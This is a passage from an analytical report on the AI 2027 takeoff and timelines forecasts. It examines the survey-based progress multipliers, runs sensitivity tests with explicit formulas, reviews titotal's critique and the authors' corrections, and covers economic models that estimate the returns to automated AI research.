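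They next estimated the multiplier in steps. The first step assumes that every researcher at the company works 30 times faster on the same hardware. Each then has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of work, so the estimate depends on how much a shortage of compute slows research. In an informal poll, the median answer from six AI safety researchers was that they would work at 60% of normal speed with a tenth of their compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because work at the leading companies depends more on compute. A Twitter poll with 185 responses also supported a lower figure, since its respondents expected to gain more from extra compute than the six did.

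The AI 2027 takeoff forecast extrapolates from 40% with a tenth of the compute to 22% with a thirtieth, which gives a multiplier of about 7 (30 × 0.22). Its formula, 0.4 raised to the power log 30/log 10, actually gives 26%, which would make the multiplier 7.7. Lowering the poll's answer from 60% to 40% had a larger effect, since the same formula gives a multiplier of 14 with 60%.

They multiplied the 7 by 3 to account for having 30 times as many workers, and by 2.5 to account for raising everyone to the level of the best researcher. The 3 came from brainstorming what the extra workers could do. They then multiplied by a "wildly" guessed factor of between about 0.25 and 0.95, because AIs that are copies of one another would share blind spots. The result was 26, with a 90% interval of 8 to 139.

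The factor of 2.5 came from a survey of their own. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 before seeing the replies. Because a real company already employs some of its best people, they assumed that its speed was halfway between the two cases in ratio terms, which leaves a further speedup of 2.5, the square root of 6.25.

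The third estimate used interviews from Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), conducted in March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewer asked them how long several years of ordinary progress would take if their company had 30 AI copies of each person, all working 30 times as fast, while compute kept growing at its usual rate.

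| Interviewee | Ordinary progress and time needed with the AI copies | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4 or 5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5; 2 to 2.5; 3 |
| 2 | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3 or 4 | 10; 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 or 2 | 3; 5 to 10 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland summarised these answers as a speed-up of about 5. They doubled it because the interviewees were estimating progress as a whole, and about half of that comes from growing compute, which the AI copies would not accelerate. They then multiplied by the factor of 2.5 from their own survey, since the interviewer had asked about copies of ordinary staff. The result was a speed-up of 24, with a 90% interval of 5 to 112.

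The interviewees' answers varied widely. Interviewee 4 expected a tenfold speed-up over three years' worth of progress but only about threefold over ten years' worth, while interviewee 5 expected the speed-up to grow. If each person counts once, leaving out interviewee 3 lowers the average from 5 to about 3.6 and the final estimate from 24 to about 18. Like Kokotajlo and Lifland, the interviewees also estimated separate sources of speed-up, and again multiplying these together gave a higher figure than the direct answers. The products averaged 14, nearly three times the average direct answer.

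Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the step-by-step and interview estimates were so close, and settled on 25. The agreement is weaker than it looks, since both estimates include the factor of 2.5 from the same eight friends. The two methods also differ on the one workforce that both cover, 30 copies of every existing researcher at 30 times the speed. The step-by-step method gives 7 × 3 = 21 for it, and the interviews give 5 × 2 = 10. The final figures are close because only the step-by-step method includes a penalty for shared blind spots, which roughly halves its result. With the same penalty, the interview estimate would be about 12.

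### Extending the multipliers beyond the best human

For the SIAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland used their eight friends' estimates of how much difference research taste makes by itself. The median answer was that a company whose researchers all had the best person's taste would progress 3.25 times as fast as one whose researchers all had the median person's. Kokotajlo and Lifland used this lower figure because coding would no longer be holding research back by then. An SIAR is two of these median-to-best gaps above the best human, and 3.25² is about 10, so they multiplied the SAR's 25 by 10 to get 250.

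The AI 2027 takeoff forecast estimates that ASI is 1.25 jumps beyond SIAR, where one jump is the distance from SAR to SIAR. At a tenfold gain per jump, that would multiply the pace of progress by about 18. The forecast lowers this to 8 because of expected diminishing returns, so the progress multiplier rises from 250 at SIAR to 2,000 at ASI.

The friends had compared human researchers with one another, so getting from their answers to 250 requires assuming that the gains from better taste continue at the same rate far above the human range. Kokotajlo and Lifland argued that these gains show no sign of levelling off among the best humans, and that it would be a coincidence if the best person alive were near the limit of what is possible. They guessed that better selection of experiments could speed up research at least a thousandfold, but compared themselves to a caveman wading into the ocean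 and wondering how deep it gets miles from shore.

Forethought's interviewees disagreed about how far an AI could surpass people in research taste, the skill of choosing experiments. One argued that many people already choose experiments very well, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could do. Another thought that a few experiments provide most of the value, so an AI that could pick them out would gain a great deal. The forecast depends on the second view. If noise keeps research taste from improving much, the multiplier might never get far past 25, and at that speed, work that would take humans alone 95 years would take almost four.

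### How the later human-only times follow from the earlier ones

Nobody has an intuition about how long unaided humans would need to get from an SAR to an SIAR, so Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated it. They assumed that each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies the value of the AI's work by a fixed factor. An SIAR is twice as far above an SAR as an SAR is above an automated version of the company's median researcher, so getting from an SAR to an SIAR takes twice as many doublings as getting from the automated median researcher to an SAR.

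They estimated that it would take 10 years of research, at the 2025 rate of effort, to reach the automated median researcher, and guessed another 5 to reach an SAR. The total rises from 10 to 15, a factor of 1.5. Twice as many doublings means a factor of 1.5², so

15 × 1.5² − 15 = 18.75,

or about 19 years.

Small changes in the guess of 5 years have large effects. If m is the number of years from the median researcher to an SAR, the formula becomes

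(10 + m) × ((10 + m)/10)² − (10 + m).

Kokotajlo and Lifland also worked out a second case with m = 10, for which the calculation gives 60 years. Their 80% interval for m ran from 1 to 25 years, which gives a range of 2.3 to 394 years, almost exactly the interval in the forecast. The upper limit of 25 seems too high by their own account. They justified it with a one in ten chance that the gap from SC to SAR would exceed 20 human-only years, but their summary gives 10 years instead of 20. An upper limit of 13 years for m would reduce the 394 years to about 100.

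For the last phase they used the same rule with 1.5 jumps instead of 1.25, again to allow for diminishing returns. By the time of an SIAR, total effort has reached 33.75 years, and each jump multiplies it by 2.25. The last phase therefore takes 33.75 × 2.25^1.5 − 33.75, or about 80 years. The simulation, which draws each input from a range, gives a median of 95 years and the upper limit of a million years, which Kokotajlo and Lifland considered too high.

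So the first guess of 4 years largely determines the 19 and the 95. It also determines r, the returns parameter, which here means the number of doublings in the value of AI's work per doubling of total research effort. In the central case, 0.6 doublings of effort produce a fivefold gain, or 2.3 doublings, so r is about 4. Tom Davidson, whose economic model inspired the rule, put r at 2 in 2022 and later at 1.2. The forecasters defended their higher figure by noting that he mostly measured how efficiently new software could match old performance, which may miss improvements that let AI do new things. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) later described the team's old value of r as "crudely estimated".

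### What the forecast left out

Kokotajlo and Lifland listed two omissions, which they attributed to lack of time. The first was uncertainty about the multipliers. The simulation draws the human-only times from wide ranges but fixes the SAR's multiplier at 25, although the step-by-step estimate ranged from 8 to 139. This omission makes the intervals around the dates too narrow.

The forecast also omitted growth in the compute available for training and experiments. Including it would make very long takeoffs less likely, because new chips could restart progress after software had stalled. The AI Futures Project later found this effect in its successor model. That model has a slower median takeoff but still gives a 38% chance of one as fast as the old median.

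Lifland and Kokotajlo also did not have time to each make their own estimate of every parameter. Lifland supplied some of the numbers and Kokotajlo the others, and they thought the combined forecast was closer to Kokotajlo's view. For a second opinion, they asked four professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch, who considered only the first two phases.

| Quantity | Kokotajlo and Lifland | FutureSearch |
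|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR, calendar time | 0.3 years (90th percentile 0.95) | 0.55 years (0 to 2.1) |
| SAR to SIAR, human-only time | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 11.5 years (1.75 to 27) |
| SAR to SIAR, calendar time | 0.3 years (0.04 to 56) | 1 year (0.1 to 2.1) |

Four people contributed to the first row and three to the others. FutureSearch expected the two phases to take about two and a half times as long as Kokotajlo and Lifland did. But it thought getting from SAR to SIAR would take fewer human-only years, so it must have expected AI to speed up research much less. Dividing the medians gives an average speedup of roughly 12 times in that phase, compared with 63 times for Kokotajlo and Lifland. FutureSearch also gave far less weight to very long delays.

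In *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025) explain FutureSearch's reasons for expecting slower progress. Experiments can take weeks or months to produce a result, and researchers need to know a great deal about their organisation and the outside world. A company might also prefer to sell products instead of devoting most of its resources to research, or the government might intervene. Only the first two reasons bear on how fast an SAR could work, since the others concern how much work a company would let it do.

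FutureSearch also expected the takeoff to begin later, and Schwarz put its median for the SC at 2033. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (April 2026) brought the forecast forward to 2031. Its author still thought the bottlenecks were real but had begun to doubt that they would slow development so much.

### What surveys about an imaginary workforce can show

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, describes the team's evidence in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. The team believed that smarter AI could speed up research without more compute, partly because of "armchair attempts to enumerate possibilities" and partly because of surveys in which researchers "mostly said somewhat faster".

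Surveys are good evidence for a claim of that kind. Forethought's interviewees expected that thirty copies of everyone, all working 30 times as fast, would make progress between 1.5 and 20 times as fast, even though that is 900 times as much labour. Most of them named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. They deal with that constraint every day, so their agreement that extra labour would help, but far less than proportionally, deserves some weight.

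The interviews are weaker evidence on the difference between 5 and 20, because nobody has worked with such a labour force. The interviewees also weren't a neutral sample, since Forethought found them through professional contacts and thought they mostly represented researchers who expect fast progress. One interviewee objected that AI would never resemble a sped-up human, because it would be much better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

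People can also disagree about what a hypothetical question means. In a pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned eight people with AI forecasting experience and ten superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on other subjects. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it.

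The experts' median probability of a threefold acceleration in AI progress by the 2029 deadline was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. Assuming AI had first outperformed people on month-long, open-ended research projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. A threefold acceleration is about what the SC's multiplier of 5 implies for overall progress if half of progress comes from software. Both groups thought such a speed-up unlikely even with AI that good at research, though the deadline probably lowered their answers.

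The participants' explanations showed that they had pictured different scenarios. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, while superforecasters were split. METR warned that some of its averages were fragile because answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. Wording alone can also shift forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI academics that the AI Futures Project cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for full automation of all occupations.

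The question about the best and median researchers is easier to test, because both kinds of people exist. A company could check the answer of 3.25 by giving researchers the same compute and comparing what they learn from it. The larger unknown is how quickly AI's research taste improves as it becomes more capable. Lifland told AXRP that hardly anyone has studied this publicly, and suggested testing how well AI systems predict the results of experiments.

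## How much the forecast moves when its numbers and rules are changed

A forecast based on guesses can still be useful if changing the guesses barely changes its result. Readers can check this by hand for the AI 2027 takeoff forecast, because Kokotajlo and Lifland published a median for every input and one short formula converts human-only times and progress multipliers into calendar time.

The forecast depends on the model's parameters, which are numbers such as the multiplier of 25 for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). It also depends on the model's form, meaning the rules that connect those numbers, such as how the multiplier rises between two thresholds. A simulation that draws its inputs from ranges shows only the effect of changing the numbers, because every run follows the same rules.

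### The time one phase takes

Let H be the human-only time of a phase, and let the multiplier climb from m₁ at its start to m₂ at its end. Suppose the climb is exponential, so that each equal step of progress raises the multiplier by the same percentage. After x human-only years of progress, the multiplier is

m(x) = m₁ × (m₂/m₁)^(x/H).

At that point, one human-only year of progress takes 1/m(x) calendar years. Adding these up from x = 0 to x = H gives the length of the phase:

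T = H × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁).

From superhuman coder (SC) to superhuman AI researcher (SAR), H is 4 years and the multiplier rises from 5 to 25, so T = 4 × 0.16/1.61, or 0.40 years. The next two phases take 0.30 and 0.16 years, for a total of 0.85 years, or about ten months.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation gave medians of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 years. The first median is lower than 0.40 because of the 15% chance that the first SC is already an SAR. Counting those cases as zero lowers the median human-only time to about 3.3 years, and the formula then gives 0.33 years. For the 90th percentile of the same phase, the formula gives 0.93 years, close to the simulation's 0.95.

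The forecast's median for the whole takeoff is 13 months, though the medians for the individual phases add up to ten. A phase can run years over its median but only months under it, so the total usually exceeds that sum.

Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the multiplier as interpolated "over time", but if it rose exponentially with calendar time instead of progress, the last two phases would take 0.19 and 0.11 years, which doesn't match their results. The code is public in uvafan's repository, *AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations*, and anyone can run it with other parameters. The recalculations below use the formula and the published medians instead of the code, and are not Kokotajlo and Lifland's own figures.

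### Other rules between the same thresholds

The table keeps every published median and changes only what the multiplier does between thresholds.

| Rule within each phase | SC to SAR | SAR to SIAR | SIAR to ASI | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier stays at its starting value | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 1.94 |
| Time per unit of progress falls in a straight line | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 1.11 |
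| Multiplier rises exponentially with progress | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| Multiplier rises in a straight line with progress | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| Multiplier takes its final value at once | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.28 |

The top and bottom rows are limits. Any multiplier that starts and ends each phase at the published values, and never decreases during the phase, gives a total between 0.28 and 1.94 years. The three gradual rules give totals between 0.63 and 1.11 years, a range of about six months.

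Each interpolation rule assumes a different multiplier for AI systems partway between two thresholds. Halfway from SC to SAR, the exponential rule gives a multiplier of about 11 and the straight line gives 15. Kokotajlo and Lifland mention their choice of rule only in a footnote, and none of their surveys asked about a system partway between thresholds.

A mistake in a rule of this kind made the companion timelines forecast nine months too early. The corrected rule applies exponential growth only to the part of the multiplier above 1. This correction would add about four days to the takeoff forecast, because the multiplier there starts at 5.

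### Other numbers under the same rule

The next table goes back to the exponential rule and changes one input at a time, setting it to each end of Kokotajlo and Lifland's interval. Their intervals are 90% for the multipliers and 80% for the human-only times.

| Input | Median | Interval | Total takeoff in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC multiplier | 5 | 3.4 to 10 | 0.97 to 0.72 |
| SAR multiplier | 25 | 8 to 139 | 2.07 to 0.31 |
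| SC to SAR, human-only years | 4 | 1.5 to 10 | 0.61 to 1.45 |
| SAR to SIAR, human-only years | 19 | 2.3 to 380 | 0.59 to 6.5 |
| SIAR to ASI, human-only years | 95 | 2.4 to 1,000,000 | 0.70 to about 1,700 |

The SAR multiplier affects the forecast much more than the SC multiplier because the table keeps the SIAR and ASI multipliers at 10 and 80 times the SAR multiplier. Halving the SAR multiplier therefore doubles the length of both later phases. If takeoff starts in March 2027, ASI arrives in the summer of 2027 with a SAR multiplier of 139, but in the spring of 2029 with a multiplier of 8.

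The simulation fixed the multiplier at 25, so the published intervals include none of this variation. Lowering the multiplier only as far as 12, which is the interview estimate after the penalty for shared blind spots, makes the takeoff last a year and a half.

The later multipliers are uncertain too. If better research taste stops helping above the human range and the multiplier stays at 25 after the SAR, the whole takeoff lasts five years, even though the human-only times are unchanged.

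Changing one input at a time also understates the effect of guesses that affect several inputs. For example, both later human-only times depend on the guess that it takes 5 years to get from an automated median researcher to an SAR. If that guess is 10 years instead, the two times rise to 60 and 560 years, and the takeoff lasts 2.3 years, even if the first phase stays at 4 human-only years.

### Why the median and the tail behave differently

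The last phase has by far the longest human-only time, 95 years, but makes up only 19% of the 0.85-year total. Doubling that time to 190 years adds two months to the total. The first phase accounts for 47%, so the guess of 4 years from SC to SAR affects the median more than anything in the last phase does.

The long tail comes mostly from that last phase. Its 90th percentile is a million human-only years, which the formula converts to about 1,700 calendar years. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the upper bound as more than 100 years. Half of the runs finish in about a year, but if one in ten lasts 1,700 years or longer, the average over all runs is at least 170 years, which makes it almost useless as an estimate of how long a typical run takes.

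The million years come from repeated multiplication. Each jump the size of SAR to SIAR multiplies total research effort by 2.25 at the medians. The simulation draws the number of jumps in the last phase from a range that goes up to 7.5, five times the median. With 7.5 jumps, the phase takes nearly 15,000 human-only years. If the guess of 5 years is also at its upper end of 25, each jump multiplies effort by 12.25, and the phase takes about 60 billion human-only years. The multiplication rule seems reasonable for one or two jumps, but this last case extrapolates it over ten orders of magnitude.

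Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for the time from SAR to SIAR has an upper bound of 56 calendar years, which doesn't fit the rest of their forecast. Their upper bound for the human-only time is 380 years, which the formula converts to about 6 calendar years. Even at a constant multiplier of 25, the work would take only about 15 years. Their upper bound for the date of the SIAR, 2034, also fits 6 years but not 56. A misplaced decimal point would explain the discrepancy, since 5.6 years would be about right.

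### titotal's critique of the timelines forecast

In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal published the best-known critique of the AI 2027 models, a long attack on the companion forecast of when an SC will arrive. The AI 2027 team paid titotal $500 for finding errors, then replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*.

The simpler of the two methods in AI 2027's timelines forecast extends METR's time horizon until it is long enough for a superhuman coder (SC). It starts in March 2025, when AI could complete 15-minute tasks 80% of the time, with an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave 45% weight to exponential growth, in which the doubling time stays constant, 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% to slower growth. Nikola Jurkovic, who worked on the forecast with him, gave superexponential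 growth 40%. These weights apply before the model adds any speed-up from AI doing research.

If the first doubling takes t months and the doubling ratio is b, then n doublings take

t × (1 − bⁿ)/(1 − b) months.

With b = 0.9, this never exceeds 10t, or 45 months, so the superexponential curve reaches an infinite horizon in December 2028. The table, which counts 2,000 working hours to the year, shows that the curve's date for an SC depends little on the horizon an SC needs.

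| Horizon needed | Doublings | Months if exponential | Months if superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic's median) | 10 | 45 | 29 |
| 10 years (Lifland's median) | 16 | 73 | 37 |
| 1,200 years (upper end of Lifland's interval) | 23 | 104 | 41 |
| Infinite | | Never | 45 |

titotal objected that the starting point hardly matters either. Suppose the horizon in March 2025 had been 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. An exponential curve would take 13 years longer to reach ten-year tasks, but the superexponential curve would take only eight months longer.

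The team replied that a lower starting horizon should come with a longer doubling time, because the ease of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is. They would therefore shift the whole curve to the right. Under the same 10% rule, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years, and getting back to 15 minutes would take about 160 years.

This answers the part of the objection about nanoseconds. But the forecast still has a built-in deadline, because any doubling time combined with any ratio below 1 fixes the date when the horizon becomes infinite. With a doubling time of 9 months, the upper end of the forecasters' interval, that deadline is only seven and a half years away. Within the superexponential runs, the assumed curve largely determines whether an SC arrives soon.

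### The case for superexponential growth

In his part of *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, which defends the curve, Lifland conceded that the team's original reasoning was underdeveloped and that one of its arguments was wrong. He also agreed that the recent speed-up in METR's data was weak evidence. But he now thought the probability of superexponential growth should be above 45%.

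His main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If a finite amount of effective compute is enough to build such an AI, the horizon must reach infinity at a finite level of compute, which exponential growth never does. The argument would fail if horizons measured the intrinsic difficulty of tasks instead of human working time, because there would always be harder tasks.

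The second argument is that longer tasks rely more on skills that carry over from one project to another. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes. Lifland therefore expects later doublings to need less progress than earlier ones. A counterargument is that AI learns from examples, and there are far fewer records of year-long projects than of hour-long tasks.

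Neither argument determines where the curve starts to bend. Lifland thought growth could stay close to exponential until AI was near the critical point, but considered this unlikely. His own coding experience suggested the bend would become substantial at horizons of weeks to months. He also estimated how hard various doublings would be, then checked what his estimates implied for the curve, and found the 10% rule too fast at short horizons.

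The location of the bend has a large effect on the date:

| How the doubling time changes from 4.5 months | Months to a ten-year horizon |
|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% shorter from the start | 37 |
| Constant up to a one-month horizon, then each 10% shorter | 65 |
| Constant throughout | 73 |
| Each doubling 10% longer | 168 |

Delaying the start of superexponential growth until AIs can do one-month tasks removes most of the difference between the superexponential and exponential dates. So someone could accept both of Lifland's arguments and still expect a superhuman coder more than two years after the date his curve gives.

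### What the authors corrected

titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it matched the past. It implied that AI had been slowing research down a few years earlier, which makes no sense for a multiplier measured against research without AI. The team traced this to the interpolation bug. With the bug fixed, the superexponential curve matched past horizons much better and the exponential curve matched them worse. They called the good fit lucky, because they had not run the test before publishing. They also warned against relying too much on it, since METR's series is noisy and joins together three sets of tasks.

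Another complaint was about a graph that the team had shared widely. It showed a smooth curve through METR's data, which readers could easily mistake for the model's output. The curve was a separate illustration, and a coding error made it different from the one the team had meant to draw. The team apologised, but pointed out that the model's central path had lower horizons for 2025 than the graph. New results would therefore have looked like stronger support for the model than for the illustration.

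The more elaborate method in the timelines forecast had a different weakness. It first estimated when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The forecasters fitted a curve to past scores, which gave a date in 2026, but then entered their own dates. Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The team defended using judgement here, but basically agreed that the RE-Bench step had no point.

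Fixing errors found by two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, and making a few smaller changes moved the simpler method's median with Lifland's numbers from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of an SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The new median was still well inside the original 80% interval of 2025 to 2039. The successor model, in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor had.

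titotal concluded that people shouldn't base life decisions on models without strong theory or evidence behind them. The team answered that the alternative is intuition alone, and that someone choosing whether to go to law school is betting on AI timelines either way. This is a fair defence of building a model, but it doesn't justify a narrow range of dates. The critique was most useful where it showed which rules the dates depended on.

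### Which uncertainties new evidence can reduce

Changing the numbers in the takeoff forecast moves it more than changing the rule for interpolating between thresholds. The three gradual rules give totals that differ by six months, while changing the SAR multiplier alone moves the total by 21 months, so a better estimate of that multiplier would improve the forecast more than a better interpolation rule. The rule for diminishing returns is the exception, because it produces the long tail.

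The timelines forecast is sensitive to both the doubling time and the shape of the growth curve. With exponential growth, moving the doubling time across its interval of 2.5 to 9 months puts the ten-year horizon between 41 and 147 months away. Changing the curve puts it between 37 and 168 months away. Each new AI system that METR tests helps to narrow the estimate of the current doubling time, but it gives much less evidence about growth at horizons that no system has reached, because many curves that fit the past diverge later. The team agreed with titotal on that point.

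Forecasters can still explore how a model's structure affects its forecast by building a second model with different rules. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) is based on the AI Futures Model but no longer treats research taste and software engineering as separate skills. With deliberately conservative assumptions, its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. The research note contrasts this with the AI Futures Model's fast scenarios, in which superintelligence arrives by about mid-2031. Because the simpler model changes the assumptions as well as the structure, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. Most of the simpler model's runs still end with AI research output 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035, so very fast progress doesn't depend on the more complicated structure.

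## Models of self-improvement taken from the economics of research

The speeds in the AI 2027 takeoff forecast came from surveys and guesses. Researchers who build economic models of self-improvement try to derive them from the history of research. They estimate how fast research effort has had to grow to sustain progress and how much of that effort AI could supply. Most of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995.

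### Jones's research equation

The equation relates the improvement of a technology to the people working on it:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers repeating one another's work or spending time coordinating. If λ is 0.5, a company has to quadruple its research staff to double their output. The exponent β, which is above 0, measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same staff's percentage rate of progress falls by about 30% each time the technology doubles.

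A constant number of researchers therefore can't sustain even exponential growth. Technology grows at a steady percentage rate only if research effort does too, and technology's growth rate is then λ/β times that of research effort. The ratio λ/β is the returns parameter, r. Each time research effort doubles, technology doubles r times.

Jones suggested that technology had kept growing exponentially because it allowed the population to grow, which supplied more researchers. Ord shows how AI can take over this role. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that computing power C supplies C × A units of AI labour. If AI does all the research, L equals CA, and the equation becomes

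dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β).

With C fixed, the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is above 1. Each doubling of software doubles the AI workforce, and doubling the workforce produces r further doublings of software. Aaron Roth's toy model, in which capability was the nth power of accumulated research, is the special case without duplicated effort, with n equal to r.

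Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. This exponent passes 1 at the same point as the returns parameter, but the two otherwise differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, for example, the returns parameter is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.3.

The equation models AI labour becoming cheaper but not AI becoming more intelligent. Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion. He considers it something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter.

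### Adding experiments

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as labour to think of them. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, combine the two in what economists call a Cobb-Douglas function:

research effort = L^α × C^(1−α),

where C is now experiment compute. If α is 0.6, doubling the labour without adding compute raises research effort by about 52%. Holding compute fixed also lowers the returns parameter, to r = λα/β. If doubling both labour and compute would double software twice, r at fixed compute is only 1.2.

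Kokotajlo and Lifland's rule for converting the results of their poll on compute shortages has the same form. Their adjusted figure of 40% of normal speed corresponds to an α of 0.60, and the poll's original figure of 60% corresponds to an α of 0.78.

Company spending suggests a lower value. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company chooses its inputs to minimise cost, the exponent on each input equals that input's share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. With an α of one third, the example above would have an r of 0.67, and progress would slow. However, the estimate covers the cost of producing particular models, which may differ from the cost of research as a whole.

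### From the returns parameter to a date

The returns parameter determines how the length of each doubling compares with that of the one before. This doubling ratio is

b = 2^(q(1/r − 1)).

The exponent q, which Davidson and Houlden call p, equals λα and measures how strongly research effort responds to extra labour. In the simplest case, q is 1 and the formula becomes b = 2^(1/r − 1). When b is below 1, the doubling times add up to a finite total, as they did in the superexponential timelines curve. The equation then reaches a singularity after time D/(1 − b), where D is the length of the first doubling.

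| r | b if q = 1 | Time to singularity | b if q = 0.5 | Time to singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.59 | 2.5 D | 0.77 | 4.4 D |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.4 D | 0.84 | 6.3 D |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 9.2 D | 0.94 | 17.8 D |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | Never | 1.09 | Never |

The value of r in the first row is roughly the one implied by the AI 2027 takeoff forecast, and the value in the third is Davidson and Houlden's median. If the first doubling takes a month and q is 1, the singularity comes after two and a half months in the first row and nine months in the third. Duplicated effort and limited compute can roughly double these times without changing r, because they make each doubling of AI labour less effective. Whether growth accelerates depends only on r, but predicting a date also requires q and the length of the first doubling.

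### How researchers estimate r

If software and research effort have both grown at roughly steady rates, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both rates are hard to measure. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, collects estimates of how quickly software has reduced the computing power needed for a given level of performance.

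| Field | Time for efficiency to double |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 15 to 16 months |
| Language translation | 4 to 6 months |
| Go | 4 months |
| Dota, a video game | 25 days |
| Training language models | 8 months (95% interval 5 to 14) |

The figures for translation and games come from rougher studies over shorter periods. Among computer algorithms in general, close to half of the types studied hardly improved over several decades. Eth and Davidson gave most weight to language models. The cost of running a language model of a given quality had halved about every 3.6 months, but cheaper hardware and lower profit margins may account for part of that. They therefore settled on a doubling time of about six months, between the estimates for training and running models. They measured research effort by the number of human researchers and concluded that software had probably grown faster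 than that effort.

More recent figures don't settle whether r is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort tripled each year, because AI companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grew a little over threefold. The next table shows several estimates of software progress divided by that growth in effort.

| Estimate of software progress | Growth per year | Implied r |
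|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5 times | 0.37 |
| Initial training, frontier models | 2.5 times | 0.83 |
| Initial training, earlier estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
| Eth and Davidson's six-month doubling | 4 times | 1.3 |
| All stages of development, highest estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues use the third row, which gives an r of 1. Even a single study can leave open whether r is above or below 1, since the interval of 5 to 14 months for language models gives values of r from 1.5 down to 0.54.

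These values measure the return to labour and compute together, so holding compute fixed should lower them. Counting a doubling of efficiency as only a doubling of AI labour could make them too low, because better software may also make each AI researcher smarter. Davidson and Houlden adjust for both effects and put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, which puts about 58% of it above 1 and matches their estimate of a roughly 60% chance that progress accelerates. Lowering the upper limit from 3.6 to 2.5 would reduce that chance to 50%.

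History could also be a poor guide to r after automation. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used by AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months of 2026. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than it did during the periods in which researchers measured software progress.

*Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* also questions the equation itself, suggesting that work on AI has relied too heavily on Jones's kind of model. When a product becomes too hard to improve, companies may replace it with a new one that has more room for improvement. Effort per product can then rise while steady effort on each line of products still produces steady growth. If this applies to AI, measuring progress on an old task would make research look less productive than it is.

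### How large a software intelligence explosion could be

An r above 1 means that progress accelerates at first, but not how far it goes. To estimate that, Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after AI can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They hold compute fixed and draw three inputs from ranges:

- **Initial speed-up:** software progress becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as it was from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. This range comes from surveys, a list of possible gains and a Cobb-Douglas model.
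- **Returns parameter:** r starts between 0.4 and 3.6.
- **Ceiling:** software can become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient before it reaches its limit. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

They measure the result in years of AI progress at recent rates, which include progress from both software and compute. They attribute half of that progress to compute, so software alone has to improve at six times its recent rate to produce three years of progress in one year.

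The table compares their results with a simpler calculation, in which the initial speed-up continues unchanged, with no further feedback and no ceiling.

| Outcome | Davidson and Houlden | Initial speed-up only |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years of progress in 1 year | About 60% | 60% |
| 3 years of progress in 4 months | About 40% | 21% |
| 10 years of progress in 1 year | About 20% | 17% |
| 10 years of progress in 4 months | About 10% | 0% |

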